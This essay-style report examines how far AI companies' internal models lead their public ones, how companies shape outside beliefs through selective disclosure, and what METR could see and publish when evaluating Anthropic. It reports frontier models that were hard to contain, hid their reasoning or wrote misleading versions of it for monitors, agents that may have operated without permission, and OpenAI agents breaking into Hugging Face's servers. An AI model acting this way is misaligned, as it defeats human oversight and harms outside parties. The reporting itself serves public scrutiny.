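Dividing points by the rate of progress converts them into months. At Anthropic's older rate of 15.5 points a year, reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, 5 points is 5 ÷ 15.5 = 0.32 years, or about 3.9 months. But METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

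| Rate of progress | Points a year | Time that 5 points represents | Points in a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older trend | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 3.9 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 23.3 | 2.6 months | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 29.5 | 2.0 months | 7.4 |
| 2.8 times as fast | 43.4 | 1.4 months | 10.9 |

The faster rates apply for most of 2026, so the public is about two months behind by Brinton's average. That is less than the four-month wait for Mythos, partly because Anthropic kept improving its other public models while it held Mythos back.

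The conversion assumes that a point means the same thing in every source, which may not be true. Anthropic's scores include internal benchmarks, so they differ from those published by Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index. Epoch gives Fable 5.2 a score of 173, while Kaplan gives it 179.4. Anthropic's own scores also differ between documents. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) noticed that the company's system card lists a score of 177.12 for Mythos 5.2, although it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have changed the weighting of the benchmarks.

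Any such change was probably too small to invalidate the comparison. In Kaplan's figures from December 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has 140.5. That is a gain of 10.5 points in eight months, or nearly 16 a year, which is close to the older trend Anthropic reported in the spring.

Kaplan's figures also update the estimate. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November model, the strongest the company uses internally, scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. At METR's central estimate of the pace of progress, that lead is about 2.8 months. The commenter on Lifland's post assumed a slower pace of 2 points a month and got 3.5 months.

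The gap grows between releases and shrinks when a new model comes out, so it is not necessarily 2 points worse than Brinton's average. By early December, Fable 5.2 was almost a month old. But even on the day of its release, it was 2.4 points behind a model that Anthropic had had since September.

OpenAI's gap is harder to express in points. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining losses for the company's models, including the unreleased one from November. On OpenAI's own code, that model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. The lower loss shows a better base model, but Anthropic had no capability score for it, and a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a higher score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

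Larger gaps than the one at the end of 2026 have probably existed before, even though progress is faster now. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and on release it scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. Early versions of o1 were surely weaker than the released one, so staff did not have that whole lead for all ten months.

### Will the gap grow?

If models keep improving at the recent pace, a fixed lag means a larger gap in ability than it used to. A three-month lag meant a gap of 3.9 points on the older trend and means about 7.4 now. The gap in usefulness could grow much faster than the gap in points. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with forecasts from the AI Futures Model, which projects how AI might speed up its own development. In the forecast for June 2028, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it perhaps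 twice as fast. By May 2029, the best internal model makes it 1,700 times as fast, and the older one 84 times. The forecasts are highly speculative, and the post says they probably overstate the difference, because AI often speeds up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

Patel also expects the lag itself to grow, because companies will have less incentive to release their models. Preparing a model for release takes time and people away from building the next one, a loss that grows as AI research speeds up. Patel expects AI to begin automating some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two, and each new release could then provoke workers and governments in a way that quiet internal use would not. Selling today's model also becomes less attractive if a company believes it will make far more money in the long run by being the first to reach superintelligence.

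The forum post predicts the same direction, but for a different reason. Its author says that governments will have more say over releases and that they are slow. The author guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind internal ones, and gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy.

Mills reported on November 24, 2026 that people inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.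 Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the internal models were much stronger.

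Two dozen sources is a lot for a story with anonymous sources. Kaplan's figures, published ten days later, confirmed that Anthropic was using a considerably better model, but they can't confirm the claims about danger. "Many employees" could mean a large share of the staff or a small, worried group, and critics have long suspected AI companies of using warnings about their own products as advertising. The debate had not stopped releases, since both companies had launched new public models that same month.

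If companies side with the employees who want to keep new models internal, outsiders would still see some of the results. Companies could sell products for business, science or mathematics that rely on a model without giving customers direct use of it. A drug company might benefit from this, but outside researchers would be unable to test the model's limits.

The main reason to doubt that the gap will widen without limit is that the companies need revenue. Training and running these models is extremely expensive, and a commenter on the forum post asked how the companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without selling better ones. The author replied that they might manage with Mythos-class models for some time, as more businesses learned to use them, and that they could demonstrate anything stronger privately to investors or get funding from a government. Another commenter thought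 the companies might keep selling smaller, cheaper models that improved steadily, while keeping the largest for internal use. These are all possible, but each would mean giving up sales that a rival could take.

Competition probably has the most influence on how far public models lag behind internal ones. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expects it to shorten the lag at first, and the scores at the end of 2026 support his view. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 176.4 points on AECI, only 3 behind Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic had tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's as released to the public. With rivals this close, a company that held back a model for half a year could lose many of its customers.

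Slower training would also narrow the gap. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the company keeps releasing finished models during that time, its public models can catch up a little with its internal ones.

The gap in ability seems likely to grow as long as progress continues at its recent pace, even if the delay before each model's release doesn't. The case that delays will lengthen is weaker, because Mythos's delay of over four months was partly a decision about one unusually capable model, and the earlier GPT-4 and o1 took longer. The incentives Patel describes would become much stronger if one company pulled clearly ahead of its rivals, which Shlegeris thinks is possible.

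## How do companies shape what outsiders believe about AI capabilities?

Outsiders can estimate the gap between Anthropic's public and internal models only because Anthropic released the scores. A company that decides which facts to release, when, and in what words has a lot of influence over what everyone else believes, even if everything it publishes is true.

### Choosing what to show

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and claimed that it outperforms other frontier models. The announcement's text names no rival, and all the comparisons are in images. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, counts 19 rows in Google's table. Argon is highest on 13, tied on one and behind on five, and Google itself produced Argon's score on ten of the 19. The audit found an outside check for only one headline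 claim. In that check, Argon leads by 1.9 points over a model that Google left off its chart.

A table that includes five losses is a fairly mild case of selective reporting, but outside testers still ranked Argon a little lower than Google's announcement did. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave Argon 166 points on its capabilities index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Argon level with Astra.

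The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the model's cost at $1.99 per task, about 60% of the $3.26 for Astra. But that figure reflected Google's half-price launch promotion. At the standard price, Argon costs $3.98 per task, about 1.2 times as much as Astra. Artificial Analysis explained this clearly, but a reader who remembers only the 60% will wrongly believe that Argon is normally cheaper than Astra.

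Companies can also select among versions of a model before publishing any score. In 2025 a team led by Shivalika Singh found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, before it launched Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. A company that publishes only that score overstates its model's ability, even though the score is real, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the company tested.

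Readers also cannot assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. In October 2026, Epoch reported on eight benchmarks it had reviewed. It verified one, called three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Leaving out a few data points can change how readers interpret the rest, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues about Anthropic's AECI scores in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reader who sees only the public models on the chart could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That reading no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are added, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders could not add those models until METR published the internal scores in November.

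Companies also choose who gets to use a model first. Artificial Analysis published its Argon scores on September 30, when only selected users had the model, so for about two weeks outsiders depended on Google and those users for information about it. Testers who want early access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it, though nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis skewed its results.

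### What silence should reveal

According to a well-known argument in economics, selective disclosure shouldn't work for long. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reasoned that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, because a seller who had good news and could prove it for free probably would.

Suppose four AI companies have models with strengths of 60, 70, 80 and 90. Outsiders know these four values but not which company has which. Each company can publish a test result that anyone can check, and each wants outsiders to think as highly of it as possible. If all four stay silent, outsiders judge each of them at the average, 75. The companies at 80 and 90 would be rated higher if they published, so they do. Outsiders now judge a silent company at 65, the average of the remaining two, so the company at 70 publishes as well. Only the weakest company stays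 silent, and outsiders can work out that its model's strength is 60.

Publishing usually has drawbacks, however. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had removed some text that would help people misuse AI and some that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Suppose that each of the four companies loses 12 points by publishing.

| Strength | Left after publishing | Outsiders' judgment if silent | Better choice |
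|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 65 | Stay silent |
| 70 | 58 | 65 | Stay silent |
| 80 | 68 | 65 | Publish |
| 90 | 78 | 65 | Publish |

Suppose two companies have models that score 60 and 70 on a capability test, and neither company discloses its score. Outsiders judge both models at 65, so they overrate one and underrate the other without knowing which is which.

The outcome also depends on what outsiders expect. If they expect the company at 80 to stay silent too, they judge silent companies at 70. Publishing would leave that company with only 68, so it stays silent. Both outcomes are stable, but outsiders learn more in the one where they expect more disclosure. This is a reason to care about norms and voluntary promises, even weak ones.

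Silence is also hard to interpret if outsiders don't know whether the company has anything to report. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises to the White House and the G7 countries. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that readers should have assumed the results were bad, but the results might have been fine and the report merely late.

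The argument fails altogether when outsiders can't check the claims. If companies can assert a strength without proof, all four will assert 90, and outsiders will learn nothing and go back to judging each at 75. Outsiders can barely check many statements about internal models, such as claims about how much AI speeds up a company's research, or Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 announcement of weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that they did not name. A company's reputation limits such claims somewhat, but only if somebody eventually finds out the truth.

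### Investors and regulators

The sellers in this theory always want to look better, but a frontier AI company wants to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators, and it often has to address both in the same public statement.

The four-company example changes if publication is free again but regulators impose restrictions worth 35 points on a company that proves a strength of 90, and leave silent companies alone. The company at 90 would have only 55 left after publishing, so it stays silent. Investors then have to allow for the chance that a silent company is very strong. The companies at 60 and 70 also stay silent, because investors value all three silent companies at their average of 73.3. Only the company at 80 publishes. Neither investors nor regulators can then distinguish the strongest model from the two weakest.

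Investors can react strongly to what they see of a company's AI. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included an error about a space telescope. Anthropic's staff had a similar reason to think about investors in the fall of 2026, when the company was preparing to go public.

US securities law discourages companies from making false claims. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The law does much less about vague claims. It is hard to disprove that AI was "a major factor" in a company's progress, whereas a figure such as "twice as fast" might turn out to be wrong. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the vaguer claim, although outsiders learn less from it.

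### The two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. The risk report that Anthropic published on August 14, 2026 is a partial exception, because METR also read a private version.

One danger the report covers is that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is reached when AI automation doubles the pace of progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company calling this threshold "a potential early warning". Anthropic is more worried about a later stage in which the gains compound and, within a year, have an effect like scaling AI up by a factor of a thousand to ten billion.

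The doubling matters for Anthropic because the company planned to have protections in place by the time its models reached the threshold, including far stronger security against theft and complete logs of its important AI development work. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing them.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

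Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

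The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. Anthropic should have included it, because the estimate was so close to the threshold that the true value could easily have been on the other side. Readers had only Anthropic's public wording for almost twelve weeks.

It is less clear that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company gave METR the private version, and METR was able to publish this criticism even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) add in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of another part of the report, but redacted nothing. The public wording also made the company's progress look slower than the private wording did, so it is unlikely to have been meant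 to impress investors. It could have helped Anthropic avoid alarming regulators or triggering its own commitments, but it could also have resulted from someone shortening a complicated paragraph.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic disclosed more than it had to. It described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily, and said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

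How capable Model 2 appears depends heavily on the measure used. On AECI, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems from Anthropic's own work, it solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% would be able to replace its research staff. If Anthropic had published only the AECI score, Model 2 would have looked like a trivial update. Mowshowitz suspects the CoBench result is the better guide, because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal model broad general skills.

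Anthropic also reworded some of its thresholds. One, on novel biological and chemical weapons, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give attackers significant help, but judged that they do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they honored it anyway, since a commitment is meant to hold even when the company no longer wants to keep it.

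METR had found problems with Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026 the company concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* called this evidence inadequate, criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. As in August, METR disputed the company's account of the evidence but accepted its overall conclusion about risk. It did so because further evidence had appeared by the time of the review, including METR's own tests of the model.

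### Google DeepMind's October report and November interview

Outsiders have much less evidence for judging Google DeepMind's statements about the same question. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while humans stayed involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported, as evidence for this, that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

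On November 29 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that he credited self-improvement with strengthening the company's position against competitors.

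Both statements could be true, even though they sound contradictory. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from the first idea to a finished model. If AI makes a fifth of that work ten times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole process is only about 1.2 times as fast. A manager might honestly call that a major factor while a safety team calls it insignificant.

Kavukcuoglu also seems to have used the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release several versions of a model quickly without its best model improving any faster. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview.

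Regulators and safety researchers read safety reports, while investors read the *Financial Times*. Google's statements are consistent with an attempt to look harmless to the first group and strong to the second, but also with having a chief who talks more freely than its safety team writes.

Google could largely settle the matter by publishing its internal index with dates, including the scores of unreleased models. An outside review would also help. The contents page of the October report lists independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not for automated AI research.

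### Warnings as advertising

When a company calls a model too dangerous to release, some people take it as advertising. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the US government's mid-2026 restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, describes the restrictions as in some ways a coup for the industry, on the grounds that customers will pay more for a product so powerful that a government doesn't want anyone to have it. In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) was perplexed that the industry's warnings drew so little attention, and mentioned that some people consider them "galaxy brained marketing".

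The suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, and critics have brought up the decision to withhold it ever since.

A sincere warning can also be good publicity, so a company's motives don't settle whether the warning is accurate. But some kinds of evidence help separate warnings from marketing.

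A warning is more credible if the company gives something up by issuing it. Anthropic gave up months of revenue from public sales of Mythos Preview. The loss was smaller than it looks, though, because its staff kept using the model, selected partners had access, and the company may have needed part of the time to build safeguards. The request to limit GPT-5.6's release came from the government, which suggests that someone other than the seller was worried, although officials may have relied partly on what the companies had told them.

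Specific claims are more credible than general ones because outsiders can prove them wrong. The claim that a model is dangerous is nearly impossible to refute, but the claim that it found a flaw in a particular program is easy to check once the program's makers have fixed the flaw. Until then, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its description of the flaw, a short code that reveals nothing about what the description says. When the company later publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the code and that the company had the finding when it said it did.

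If a company's warnings were mainly advertising, its private documents should be calmer than its public ones. In August, Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was more alarming than its public one. The public report also included unflattering facts, such as the 133 million contractor conversations that Anthropic ran with its bioweapons filters off. This is decent evidence that the warnings are not purely marketing, at least at Anthropic. But as Mowshowitz points out, a favorable reading of the report depends on presuming that the company did not silently leave out the worst of it.

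The claims about Mythos have held up fairly well where outsiders could check them. METR rates models by the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours, where METR's tests become unreliable. METR therefore couldn't measure the model's ability exactly, but it could see that the model was exceptional. The security company Palo Alto Networks called the latest frontier models "a step-change in capability". This is weaker evidence, because the company was one of Anthropic's chosen partners for Mythos and sells protection against hackers.

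Events at OpenAI, a competitor, support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and by August the company was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. These cases make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its product, though they are not direct evidence about Mythos.

The claim that an immediate public release of Mythos would have done serious damage is harder to test. Anthropic held the model back, so nobody knows what would have happened. Defenders used the delay to repair software, but attackers might have achieved much less than Anthropic feared even without those repairs.

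### When outsiders were too skeptical

Outsiders can also be wrong to discount everything the companies say. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the better-informed outside researchers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, METR's separate assessment estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3, so Greenblatt may have been nearly right, but the companies' account currently looks closer to the truth.

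Mowshowitz found it odd that so many people were surprised. People inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew was alarming, and he thinks others should have given that more weight. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

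Some outsiders think the companies' warnings are too mild. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called Anthropic "absolutely right" to warn about recursive self-improvement, but argued that the company had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. Companies can also underestimate their own models without a motive, as Anthropic did in August with the Riemann hypothesis.

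## What can an independent evaluator see, and what may it publish?

Most of what outsiders know about the pace of Anthropic's research comes from METR, which learned it because Anthropic let METR employees work at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Together they did about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They published their conclusions on November 5, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

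### Inside Anthropic's records

The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data, according to Bot Mutiny.

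Brinsa writes that METR got wider access than it had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not request or get a chance to try the unreleased models. That makes some sense, because measuring a change of pace requires a long series of scores from many models, all produced in the same way, and a few weeks with the newest model would not supply one. But METR had to take the scores from Anthropic's records. If the company had tested a model badly or recorded a score wrongly, METR could have noticed only by comparing records or questioning staff.

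### What the numbers measure

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers tasks that somebody can state clearly and grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence for this is AECI, the benchmark index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for error in each model's score, not for METR's choice of which models to include.

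A larger uncertainty comes from the scale itself. Suppose a new model solves 90% of a test and its predecessor solved 80%. The improvement may be small or large, depending on how much harder the extra tasks were, which METR has to estimate from the results. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and METR has to rely on other evidence, much of which the public cannot see.

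METR also ran the comparison on models from all developers, and the figure fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the industry-wide figure may be the misleading one.

Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, so the later rise may look larger than it is. But the scores of the newest internal models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

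METR's last figure is a guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR is much less sure of the 80%, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

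### Why staff report being 12 times faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average answer for October was about 12 times. METR considered this very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already cited research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

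Even if the 12 is exactly right, it is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run to finish. One researcher told METR that before AI could help, some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that staff now test far more ideas. But many ideas fail no matter how quickly they are tested.

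Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the combined growth rate to double. For example, if each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, methods must now contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

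Better methods come from researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, using a standard formula from economics in which output rises with the square root of each. If computing power doesn't speed up, researchers have to work 4 times as fast to double the rate at which methods improve, and 9 times as fast to triple it. She raises the 9 to about 10 because researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work.

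Starting from the staff's figure gives a similar result. People who work 12 times as fast would improve methods about 3.5 times as fast (roughly the square root of 12). With one unit of growth from computing power and 3.5 from methods, the total is 4.5 instead of 2, or about 2.2 times the old pace. The two numbers are compatible, but neither is good evidence for the other. The close match is partly luck, since Cotra chose a very simple formula and says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible.

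### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

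Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the missing details had commercial value and might also help rivals speed up.

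This is a serious reason, especially for a company whose chief executive had argued in September that the whole industry should slow down. It is also convenient, because the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was two weeks from its stock market debut. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

The redactions affect some of the most important steps in the argument. Cotra writes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep the pace from rising further. METR reported finding no obvious bottlenecks, but readers can't see what it checked or how thoroughly.

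Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Someone who read the full version might become more convinced that AI is speeding up research, or might only understand better why the team disagreed.

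Readers have to trust that METR weighed this evidence sensibly and that Anthropic gave METR honest and reasonably complete records. METR conceded that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Some of METR's own employees are in the same position. Cotra, for example, had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote about it. Under the confidentiality policy METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved receive information about unreleased models, and they use codenames when discussing it.

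Redactions can do less damage than this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and the redacted drafts of its own document, so METR could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. METR found them justified on balance. In November 2026, Anthropic was cutting the evaluator's argument instead, and nobody outside the two organizations could offer a second opinion.

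### The four-company pilot

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not have made the operation very hard to stop.

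METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

Other terms favored the companies. Any of them could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its information, so the public would presumably not know if a fifth company had joined and then dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

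METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report was much lighter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's private version of the report, and they expected later projects to have different terms.

| | Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of unreleased models | Yes | No | No |
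| Other private evidence | Information on abilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | The private risk report | Internal scores, training and staffing data, about 15 interviews |
| Company's power over publication | Could redact its own information or leave silently | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it judged highly relevant | Anthropic made none | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. A table lists what METR could not discuss |

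The formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learned. Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less power, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding. Wider access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but it can also increase the share of the evidence that readers can't check.

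### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. When Amodei promised this access in September, he compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

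Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A bank supervisor has legal power over the bank, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many friends in the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under the same rules.

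The criticism of METR's authority is correct, though Anthropic would now face some consequences for ending the access. Amodei publicly committed to providing it, and the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Gyges's suggestion in September that METR is too friendly to criticize Anthropic fits the record less well. In May, METR had already publicly called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. In November, METR published a report that found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

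Money is probably not METR's main weakness either. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though companies do give it access and tokens. According to METR's *Updates*, it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Without AI companies' goodwill, METR could most likely survive, but it could not study their internal models.

METR acknowledges that this dependence affects its work. In its report on the four-company pilot, it wrote that it needs strong working relationships with the companies, so it offered them a silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report which was the most careful. It sometimes left out unflattering claims, though it said these were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

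This kind of restraint is harder for outsiders to detect than redactions. METR can tell readers that Anthropic removed a paragraph, but readers won't hear about a question METR decided not to ask. Company employees may also hold back, especially after OpenAI fired its technical contact for METR in a dispute over information handling.

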